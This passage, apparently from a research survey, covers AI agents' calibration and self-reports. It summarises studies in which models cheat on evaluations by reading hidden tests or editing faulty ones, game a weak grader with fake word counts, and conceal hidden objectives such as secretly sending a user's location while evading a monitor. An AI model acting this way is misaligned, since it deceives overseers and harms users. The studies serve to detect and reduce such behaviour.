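A lower ECE does not show that the reviewers found the right bugs. Since the models were far too confident, anything that lowered all their predictions would have improved their calibration. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared how much confidence fell for good patches and for bad ones:

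| Model | Fall for successful patches | Fall for failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT, the gain came only from lowering confidence uniformly. *Platt scaling*, a standard correction that fits an S-shaped curve to past predictions and results, reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of its ordinary reviews to 0.01. But GPT distinguished good patches from bad ones so poorly that a well-calibrated version would have to give most patches a probability of success near 35%. Unlike asking the model to look for bugs, Platt scaling also requires known outcomes.

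Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell further for failed patches than for successful ones, which may mean they found some real faults. But neither difference was statistically significant ($p$ = 0.18 and 0.09).

The search for bugs also made the three models agree less often. Before the work, they made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. After the search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. As with the ensembles of reward models discussed earlier, agreement between the models was weak evidence that they were right, because they made the same mistake.

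### What overconfidence does to decisions

An agent that estimates its chances of success poorly may take on work it should refuse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. Accepting a contract earned the model $1 if the program worked and cost it $1 if it didn't. Half of the contracts were for tasks that all the models could solve and half for tasks that none could. The researchers told the model after each accepted contract whether it had succeeded, and instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

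If a model estimates its chance of success at $p$, its predicted earnings are $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars per contract. A model that predicts 80% for every contract would predict earnings of 60 cents on each, but in this experiment it would earn nothing on average because it would fail half of them. A model that predicted perfectly would accept only the contracts it could fulfil and average 50 cents per offer.

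The models made sensible decisions given their own predictions. Each mostly accepted contracts above some level of confidence and declined those below it, which fits the economic model of a cautious person maximising expected benefit. This pattern is also some evidence that the percentages a model states are connected to how it acts. The models still earned less than they could have, because they overestimated their chances of success.

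Experience helped some models more than others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and continued to earn about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting roughly half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although its discrimination did not improve. In this setup, the average profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of solvable contracts accepted} - \text{share of unsolvable contracts accepted})$$

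A model that accepts every contract earns nothing, however well it ranks them. If a model accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 30% of the others, it earns 20 cents per offer. Sonnet could already distinguish solvable contracts from the others to some extent, and it made use of this ability once it became more selective. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

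These contracts were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary work, because they came from the two extremes of difficulty. In a separate test on all 1,140 benchmark tasks, every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at these predictions, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose.

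Barkan and colleagues also had ten models estimate their chances of success after every action on 499 longer software tasks. Only four were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first action, and models trained to reason at length had no advantage. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself for the estimate, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy.

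### Newer models and other kinds of task

Models from 2026 still misjudge their own work. In a preliminary experiment for *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to score their work from 0 to 100 after rebuilding a program, then compared the scores with hidden test results. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. They often gave themselves about 80, and their scores correlated only weakly with how well they had done on each task.

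In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its results, while Opus 5 mostly underestimated them. Opus 5 averaged 96.8% on the tests, which left almost no room to overestimate, so its underestimates don't necessarily show that it knew its abilities better. An agent can stop being overconfident by improving at the task while giving itself the same score. The agents' self-assigned scores estimate quality rather than the probability of success, so they are not directly comparable with Kaddour and colleagues' results.

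How well agents can tell their successes from their failures depends heavily on whether a failure leaves visible signs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) asked four models for their confidence after they finished tasks in three environments. In ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science experiments, AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. On SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro, it ranged from 0.70 to 0.83. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone and computer apps and a failed run can look normal, it averaged 0.72. A method that retrieved relevant past experience instead of using introspection raised the AppWorld average to 0.86.

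Models can be poorly calibrated even when they distinguish successes from failures well. One of the four models had an ECE of about 0.50 on SWE-bench Verified despite an AUROC of 0.70. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five of its benchmarks, with ECE between 0.24 and 0.66, whichever of three methods it used to express uncertainty.

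A model's internal activations may contain information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its text. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used the activations of three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict success on command-line, database and Python tasks. These predictions were better than those based on the models' outputs. The method requires access to the model's internals and examples of success and failure to learn from.

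A model can predict its own success well without self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models largely agree about which subjects are hard, and that only about 4% of the measurable variation in their capabilities across subjects was specific to a particular model. A model could therefore predict many of its results from a general idea of what language models find difficult. Such predictions are still useful for choosing tasks, but they won't reveal weaknesses that other models don't share.

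### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train an agent to predict its success by rewarding accurate predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in text-based games. At every step, the model stated an action and its confidence $c$ that it would eventually complete the task. When the game ended, the result $Y$ (1 for success, 0 for failure) applied to every step of that attempt. The reward for a stated confidence was based on the Brier score:

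$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

Let $p$ be the true probability of success. With probability $p$ the attempt succeeds and the reward is $1-(1-c)^2$, and otherwise it is $1-c^2$. The average reward is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

Expanding the squares and collecting terms gives

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The agent's choice of $c$ affects only the last term, which is smallest when $c = p$, so the agent scores highest on average by stating the true probability. With a 20% chance of success, it scores an average of 0.84 if it says 20%, 0.80 if it says 0% and 0.35 if it says 90%. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

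Under some sensible-looking rewards, an agent earns more by misreporting its chance of success. Suppose the reward is $1 - |c - Y|$, where $c$ is the agent's stated probability of success and $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent with a 20% chance of success would earn 0.68 on average by saying 20% and 0.80 by saying 0%, so it would learn to round every probability to 0 or 1.

As with the robots in the previous section, an agent that is much worse at the task can get a better Brier score, so this reward could encourage failure if used alone. Hathidara avoids this by also rewarding success. With equal weights, an honest agent with probability $p$ of success gets an average total reward of $p + 1 - p(1-p) = 1 + p^2$, which rises with $p$.

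### What the trained agent learned

In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, training reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the method. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%. Training that rewarded only the correct format for stating confidence had no such effect.

Much of this improvement came from learning that failure was common. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. The untrained agent's average confidence was 47.5%, and training lowered it to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have had an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero without distinguishing between tasks.

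In the live experiments, every version of the Brier reward included a small extra term to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. In two versions, this term was $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$. When it is added to the basic Brier reward, an agent with a 20% chance of success maximizes its expected reward by reporting about 29% confidence. This may be why these two versions ended with an ECE of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the two that used a different term.

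Discrimination also improved, but by less than calibration. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Before training, the agent's most probable confidence at the first step was exactly 50% on each of 64 tasks. After training, its confidence at the first step gave some indication of which tasks it would complete.

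### Recognising a hard task and recognising a failing attempt

An agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones without noticing when a particular attempt is going wrong. Suppose it tries an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, then tries a hard one ten times and succeeds once. It always gives its chance of success as 90% on the easy task and 10% on the hard one. Its calibration is perfect and its AUROC over all 20 attempts is 0.90. But within each task it gives successful and failed attempts the same confidence, so its AUROC there is 0.5.

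This agent's confidence would help a manager decide which tasks to delegate, but not whether to stop an attempt or reject a finished result.

Hathidara let the agent try each task several times, to measure separately how well it told tasks apart and how well it told successful from failed attempts at the same task. In ALFWorld, the AUROC for telling tasks apart in the first three steps rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. The AUROC for telling attempts apart was 0.61 before training and did not improve significantly in any version. Few tasks had both successes and failures, so the experiment could have missed a modest gain. In TextWorld, another text game, the agent got better at telling attempts apart in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole attempt.

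Attempt length can inflate these results. If failed attempts run until the time limit, most late steps belong to failures, and an agent can score well just by becoming less confident over time. In tests on recorded games, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, higher than the trained agent's in two of the three games. Looking only at early steps, or comparing attempts at the same step, removes the advantage of tracking elapsed time.

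After training, the agent can state its confidence without anyone grading its work, but during training it needs a label of success or failure for every attempt. Games supply these labels automatically, but for most open-ended work a person would have to provide them. The agent also learns to predict whatever the labels measure. Labels that recorded only whether the gravel robot reached the door would not reveal its mistake. The labels also might not show whether the agent followed its instructions along the way, which raises the separate question of whether it would report breaking them.

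### When a model's confidence becomes its reward

Labels are expensive, so some developers have tried to train models without them. One approach has a model answer a question many times and rewards each answer that matches the most common one. Another rewards the model for being confident in the words it produces. Both approaches use the model's assessment of itself as the training objective.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why this can go wrong. Let $p$ be the share of answers that match the majority. Each successful update raises this share, which amounts to multiplying its odds by some factor $k$ greater than 1:

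$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This equation does not include the correct answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers the rest of the time. If each update doubles the odds of the most common answer, that answer's share rises to 57% after one update and 96% after five. After five updates, the share of right answers is below 3%, but the model's average reward has more than doubled and, by its own measure, it is almost certain of its answer.

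A proof by He and colleagues shows that the model eventually always gives the answer that was most common at the start, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update strengthens it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion for majority voting. Training makes the model more reliable if its first choice is usually right, but reinforces the error if that choice is usually wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least reliable where labels are hardest to obtain.

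In experiments, models trained on self-generated rewards often improve at first and then collapse. He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote worked as well as training with the correct answers, or slightly better. Accuracy then fell while the reward continued to rise. They tried five kinds of self-generated reward and tuned the settings of each, but nearly all runs eventually got worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data.

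The collapsed models had learned easy ways to give consistent answers or score as confident. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a model of the same size learned to answer "1" to almost every mathematics problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its other attempts had also answered 0. In He and colleagues' experiments, some confidence-based rewards led to very short answers or endless repetition.

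On very hard problems there may be no early gain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small model on questions from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Nearly all of the model's majority answers were wrong from the start, but agreement between its answers still rose to almost 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

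This kind of training also makes the self-assessment it relies on, agreement between the model's answers, uninformative. Before training, agreement can be a useful sign that the answers are right, because it tends to be higher on questions the model can solve. Once the model answers each question the same way every time, agreement is high on every question and no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

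He and colleagues found that models trained on self-generated rewards could avoid collapse when the set of problems was small, even if all their initial majority answers were wrong. In one test, they trained a model separately on each of six problems where it mostly rewarded wrong answers, and each time it learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. But when they trained it on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on only two, and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it mainly became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

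*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that wrong votes matter less if their errors have no common direction across a batch of questions, because their effects on the model then largely cancel out. By contrast, answering "1" to every question produces errors that all push the model the same way. The paper also acknowledges that researchers have not settled when training without labels works.

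He and colleagues consider outside checks more promising, such as running a program or verifying a mathematical proof by computer. These checks don't become less reliable as the model grows more confident, but they cover only what someone has written into the test or the theorem.

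## Whether language models report their own departures from instructions

A language model can pass a test without doing what the people who set it meant. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended heavily on how to count the cheating:

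| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

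Asking the model for its chance of success would not have solved the problem, because a model that is going to cheat can correctly predict that it will pass. People who rely on a result also need to know how the model got it. One way to find out is to ask the model for a *self-report*, which is its own statement about what it did or how it tends to behave. METR lists concealing misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies, so a self-report may be false.

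### Errors a model cannot see and errors it conceals

A model may fail to report a violation because it has not detected it. It may have miscounted, misread an instruction or, like the gravel robot, never learned that something mattered. Making the model more honest would not fix this, but having it check its work more carefully might.

A model may also have information about its departure from instructions and omit or deny it in its report. The usual evidence for this is a mismatch between the report and the model's reasoning or actions. More self-checking would not help, because the model has already detected the departure.

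Many agents notice their own shortcuts. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks that each contained a planted shortcut. In one, the training data and the public test included records from the same sources, such as the same users or devices. An agent could look up a source's earlier values instead of learning the general pattern, which improved its public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources. Two language-model judges classed 57% of runs as *reward hacking*, meaning the agent got a high score in a way that defeated the purpose of the score.

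Another judge then read the runs that both had classed as hacking. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of these runs showed signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacked runs and questioned whether it was valid in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented it as a successful strategy in 43% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in 35%.

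An agent that presents a shortcut as a success isn't always concealing it. In half the runs, the instructions contained no general warning against such shortcuts, so an agent could describe its method openly without treating it as a fault. But the warning lowered the hacking rate by only 6 percentage points. In a further test, Prasad and colleagues had agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, and the hacking rate was 56% with or without this step.

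Models sometimes disclose a violation only when asked directly. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered an AI experiment and admitted it only when questioned.

### How a confession works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training models to answer that kind of question reliably. A *confession* is a second output, separate from the answer to the user:

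1. The model answers the user's request as usual.
2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed. For each one, it judges whether it complied and gives its reasons. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

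The separation matters because training would otherwise favour denial. Suppose a dishonest answer earns 1 point because the grader misses the dishonesty, and a truthful confession earns another. The model gets 2 points if it confesses, but only 1 if it denies the dishonesty and the confession judge rejects the denial. If the developers took back the first point after a confession, both choices would earn 1 point, and any chance of the judge accepting the denial would make denial the higher-scoring choice on average.

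The same network produces both its answer and its confession, and only the rewards are separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess could therefore, in theory, make it worse at its ordinary work. Its method instead uses a small set of additional weights to produce the honest report, and switches them off while the main model answers.

### Training without knowing what really happened

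Developers often don't know whether a model followed an instruction, so they can't penalise violations directly. OpenAI instead rewards the model for a structured account, backed by evidence, of what it believes it did. The method assumes that a truthful account is usually easier for a model to produce than a consistent false one that convinces the judge.

Training favours a truthful admission only if it scores higher on average than a false claim of compliance. The judge therefore needs to recognise when the evidence in a confession fails to support the claim, but it doesn't need to discover every violation itself.

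How well a judge can check a model's confession depends on the instruction. If a user asks for a sentence of exactly 12 words, the confession can quote the sentence and count its words, so a false claim is easy to disprove. But if a user asks the model to read ten documents and it reads three, a judge that cannot see which files the model opened may score a claim to have read all ten as highly as the truth.

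Errors that neither the model nor the judge detects are a further problem. When the model wrongly reports that it complied and the judge marks that report as correct, the reward makes the same mistaken report more likely.

### What the 4.4% figure measures

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on datasets designed to provoke hacking, scheming, hallucination and violations of instructions. The average rate of "false negatives" was 4.4%. It is easy to read this as the share of violations that the model failed to confess, but OpenAI defines a false negative as violating an instruction *and* not confessing. The rate is a product of two probabilities:

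$$P(\text{violates and does not confess}) = P(\text{violates}) \times P(\text{does not confess} \mid \text{violates})$$

The same 4.4% can therefore describe very different models:

| Share of answers that violate an instruction | Share of violations the model does not confess |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 5% | 88% |

A model that rarely broke instructions could have a low rate of unconfessed violations even if it hid most of the violations it committed. OpenAI's figure is an average over several datasets with different violation rates, so dividing it by an average violation rate would not give the exact share of violations that went unconfessed. The figure is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where violations should be less common than in tests designed to cause them.

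A model that confessed after every answer would have no false negatives, but its confessions would not help anyone decide which answers to check. OpenAI therefore also charts how often the model confessed falsely, after complying with its instructions, and says that confessions are generally very likely to be accurate.

As far as OpenAI's researchers could tell, almost all the missed violations occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions still worked when the model answered without first writing out its reasoning, which suggests that they don't depend on a readable record of its thinking.

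A low count of reported violations can mean that a model committed few or that it failed to report them. METR makes a similar point about misbehaviour in general. It is partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were obvious enough to detect, and says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer, because they might have learned to evade detection.

### The word-count experiment

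In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its reasoning that exact counts are hard to guarantee. It then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. The first three sentences, as printed in the post, have 11, 19 and 20 words. OpenAI interprets the labels as an attempt to trick the grader. In its confession, the model reports that it did not follow the instruction and that the first sentence does not seem to have 12 words.

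To study what happens when a model can fool its judge throughout training, the researchers also used a weaker model to score both the answers and the confessions. The weak judge rated the answers as increasingly accurate, but a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. Gabriel Wu, one of the researchers, explained that the model had learned to convince the weak judge that its lines contained the right number of words.

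The confessions improved over the same period, although the same weak judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly 100% of its violations. According to OpenAI, this happened because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the confession reward.

The experiment is good evidence that a judge can sometimes reward honest confessions even when it is too weak to grade the answers. But word counts are unusually easy to check once someone points out the problem. Confessions about whether a legal argument is misleading or a search was thorough may be harder to judge. The experiment also had no comparison run without confession training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

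### Honesty or thoroughness

Samuel Marks, who works on honesty training at Anthropic, doubted that confession training had made GPT-5 Thinking more honest. The model already confessed fairly well before the training, and the training tasks gave it no obvious reason to lie in a confession, so there may have been little dishonesty to correct. Marks thought it more likely that the model had become more thorough. A model that checks ten instructions instead of four will report more violations even if it is no more honest.

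Boaz Barak, another of the OpenAI researchers, accepted parts of this argument, agreeing that the tests encouraged bad behaviour in the answer and were not chosen to encourage lies about it afterwards. Wu added a result that supports Marks's interpretation. The researchers had examined the violations the model missed before confession training and found no deliberate omissions. If there were none in those tests, training could not have reduced them.

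Marks had also suspected that the model was learning what the training judge scored highly, but he dropped this explanation after Wu described the tests. The training judge scored the accuracy of the whole report, while the judges in the tests checked whether it admitted one particular kind of misbehaviour. Wu still saw a possible bias, because the training judge seemed to give longer confessions higher scores, and a longer report contains more sentences that another judge might count as an admission. If so, false confessions should also have become more common, and they did increase slightly in some tests.

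Wu's main counterexample was the word-count experiment, because the model had learned to deceive the grader of its answers and became more open about this in its confessions. Wu expected that the confessions would have been much less accurate without confession training, while Barak expected their accuracy to stay flat. Marks expected no decline and thought they might even improve. In unpublished experiments with a similar setup, Marks had seen no sign that models that learn to hack become more likely to hide it when asked. Running the same training without the confession reward would test these predictions.

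Wu also argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the truth is close to being more honest. That is reasonable for a user who wants to find mistakes in finished work, since either would reveal more of them. But the difference between effort and honesty matters if a model has learned to hide something, because a thorough model may know what to leave out. Marks therefore wanted a test in which the model gives dishonest confessions before training.

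He also questioned whether the special format was necessary. His own group had trained models to use a section of their output reserved for honest statements, but this worked no better than training them to be more honest in ordinary conversation. Barak remained cautiously optimistic about a separate channel and planned to test it with more training.

### Teaching a model to admit false answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, started with a model that lied. They gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a secret objective, and told it not to reveal the objective. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors but choose only American Airlines, although other flights were far cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. When questioned afterwards, the model always denied having a hidden objective.

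The researchers then applied *self-report fine-tuning*, which is further training on short conversations. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each one twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one, making 770 examples. After each answer, the user asks whether it was true, and the model replies honestly. The examples contain no secret objectives or tools, and they are shorter than the test tasks, which run for 20 to 150 turns.

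After this training, the model usually admitted to a hidden objective. The F1 score, which penalises both missed objectives and false admissions, rose from 0 to 0.98, and the model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases. When asked follow-up questions, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task, compared with none before the training. The researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip. In three of the four tasks, this did not significantly reduce the details it revealed.

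The training made the model more likely to talk about its secret objectives. During the tasks, it still carried them out and avoided detection by a monitor about as often as before.

### Which training examples matter

The effect depended on the model learning to produce the false answers as well as to admit them. Marks had heard this from one of the researchers and passed it on before the paper included it. Li and colleagues have since published a set of comparisons:

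| Training examples | Honesty about hidden objectives |
|---|---|
| The model learns to give false answers and admit them | Strong |
| The model learns only the admissions, with the false answers supplied | Much weaker in two tasks, and no details recovered in any |
| The same, with an instruction to give false answers added | Partly restored |
| Admissions match the truth but contradict what the model believes | Mostly absent |
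| Admissions match what the model believes but contradict the truth | Largely restored |

The original model could already tell correctly whether a supplied answer was true 99% of the time, so training it only to admit false answers taught it very little. Training it only to give false answers reduced this accuracy to 72%. The researchers suggest that learning to give false answers makes the model less truthful in these conversations, so learning to admit them changes the model more, and this change carries over to other situations. This fits Marks's argument that honesty training works when there is some dishonesty to correct.

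For the last two comparisons in the table, the researchers used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call those answers false did little to improve its honesty elsewhere, because it believed the answers were true. Self-report training therefore seems to bring a model's statements closer to its beliefs. If the model wrongly believes it followed an instruction, its honest report will also be wrong.

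Weaker obedience to system instructions may also explain part of the result, because a model that reveals its secret objective is disobeying the instruction to keep it secret. In a separate test where system instructions conflicted with user requests, self-report training reduced the share of cases in which the model followed the system instructions from 72% to 61%. Li and colleagues think this decline probably contributed to the confessions but was not the main cause.

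The researchers also put each objective in the model's instructions, where the model could read and repeat it. A model might be much less able to describe an objective it had acquired gradually during training. The interrogation measured whether the model had received a secret objective, not whether it had achieved it. Completion rates ranged from 45% to 100%, so a model could truthfully report an objective it had not achieved.

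### Reporting a problem before breaking a rule

An agent can confess after a violation, but developers can also give it a way to report a problem while it is still working. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested this on eight models using nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests rejected correct programs, for example, so an agent might edit the tests or write the expected outputs directly into its program to pass.

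Some agents had a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority, some had a written policy against cheating, and others had both or neither.

| What the agent had | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The share of problems solved did not change significantly, so the agents were not avoiding cheating by giving up. In 98.7% of the runs with a report, the agent did not cheat. With both the tool and the policy, only two of the eight models cheated, both of them Gemini models. Gomez cautions that nine problems are too few to show that the result would hold for other faults.

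Unlike confessions, reporting tools need no extra training and can prevent a violation. But an agent can report a conflict only if it notices one, and the gravel robot would not notice.

### From one action to a general tendency

When a model reports that it departed from an instruction, it can usually still read the answer in question, so it can recount the words or compare its program with the instructions. If someone asks whether it tends to deceive users, it has no such record and must rely on whatever it learned about itself in training.

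Models sometimes describe habits that nobody told them about. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models could describe it afterwards. Researchers call this *behavioural self-awareness*, which refers to what a model can say and does not imply consciousness. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights was enough to produce it. The model's internal representations of its habits were specific to each domain, so a model that can describe one habit may not be able to describe others.

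Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such self-descriptions follow changes in behaviour. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Both kinds of training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. The researchers then tried to reverse this effect by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code.

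At each stage, the models rated their own harmfulness in several formats, such as a choice between two words or a number on a scale. To measure actual harmfulness, another model scored their responses to 320 provocative prompts, taking the worst of ten responses to each. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | Near 0 |
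| After training on wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correction with right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After training on insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After correction with secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with measured harmfulness, but the corrected trivia models rated themselves too favourably. They were slightly more harmful than the models trained on insecure code but gave themselves much lower ratings (0.14 against 0.36). A developer who relied on the self-ratings could conclude that the correction had almost worked.

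The average does not show how much the models differed. Correction reduced the largest trivia model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18, but the two smaller trivia models still averaged about 0.55. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may only have taught the models to describe themselves as harmful, without any ability to examine their own behaviour.

These were large changes that affected behaviour across many topics. Models are much worse at describing their more ordinary tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* asked 12 models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways in nine sets of tests, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between their predictions and their measured behaviour averaged only 0.04.

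Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But a model's behaviour correlated more strongly with its predictions about capable AI agents in general (0.28), and more strongly still with other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). The predictions seemed to capture something about how AI assistants behave but very little about how the models differed from one another. The models were also biased in their own favour, predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on behaviours where a high rate is harmful.

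Questionnaires have similar problems. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave models 300 statements about typical chatbot habits, such as refusing too often or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.09 with human ratings of their behaviour. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

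For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed more closely with language-model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). Contreras concludes that agreement between a model's self-report and a language-model judge is weak evidence that either matches human opinion. Confession training also uses a language model as its judge, so people would still need to check some of the confessions.

Training a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its self-predictions, but *Strangers to Themselves* found that the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed the behaviour the model was learning to predict, so its predictions partly matched how it had behaved before training.

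## What people learn from an agent's statement of its uncertainty

A person can misjudge an agent even if the agent estimates its uncertainty well and reports it honestly. Information can disappear at any of four steps:

1. The agent forms an internal estimate, such as a posterior over rewards or the probabilities a language model gives to its possible answers.
2. It states something about that estimate, in a number, a phrase or an example of its behaviour.
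3. The person forms a belief about how far to rely on the agent.
4. The person acts, for example by starting the robot, giving another demonstration or checking an answer.

Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2021) use a similar sequence for robots in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*. In the last stage, the robot perceives what the person intends and values, and then the cycle starts again.

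An agent can estimate its uncertainty well but fail to convey it to people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a language model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 46% and then writes an explanation. The 46% may be perfectly calibrated, but a reader who sees only the explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 95%.

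### What "I have enough demonstrations" leaves out

In Trinh and colleagues' user study, the robot's announcement that it had enough demonstrations had a precise meaning. If the robot's features were the only ones that mattered, and the teacher chose good actions as reliably as the robot assumed, there was a 95% probability that its regret was at most 30% of the regret from acting at random. The short announcement leaves out four parts of this:

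- **The regret limit.** A robot with a limit of 10% and a robot with a limit of 50% make the same announcement.
- **The confidence level.** The wording is also the same whether the robot required 90% confidence or 99%.
- **The features.** The announcement does not mention that the robot ignored carpets.
- **The assumed reliability of the teacher.** A robot that treats a distracted teacher as an expert will make the announcement too early.

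A teacher who chose the limit and the confidence level already knows them, but someone who takes over the robot later does not. The list of features is probably the most useful part to disclose, because people can check it against what they want without knowing any statistics. An owner who reads that the robot considers distance, slope and bumps may notice that the list omits gravel. Teachers may also know when they were unreliable, for example because they were on the telephone during the third demonstration.

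### Numbers, labels, questions and previews

A robot could also tell its owner about its uncertainty in other ways, and each gives the owner a chance to correct something different:

| What the robot communicates | What the owner can correct | What the owner may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "I have enough demonstrations" | The decision to stop, by teaching more anyway | The limit, the confidence level, the features and the assumed reliability |
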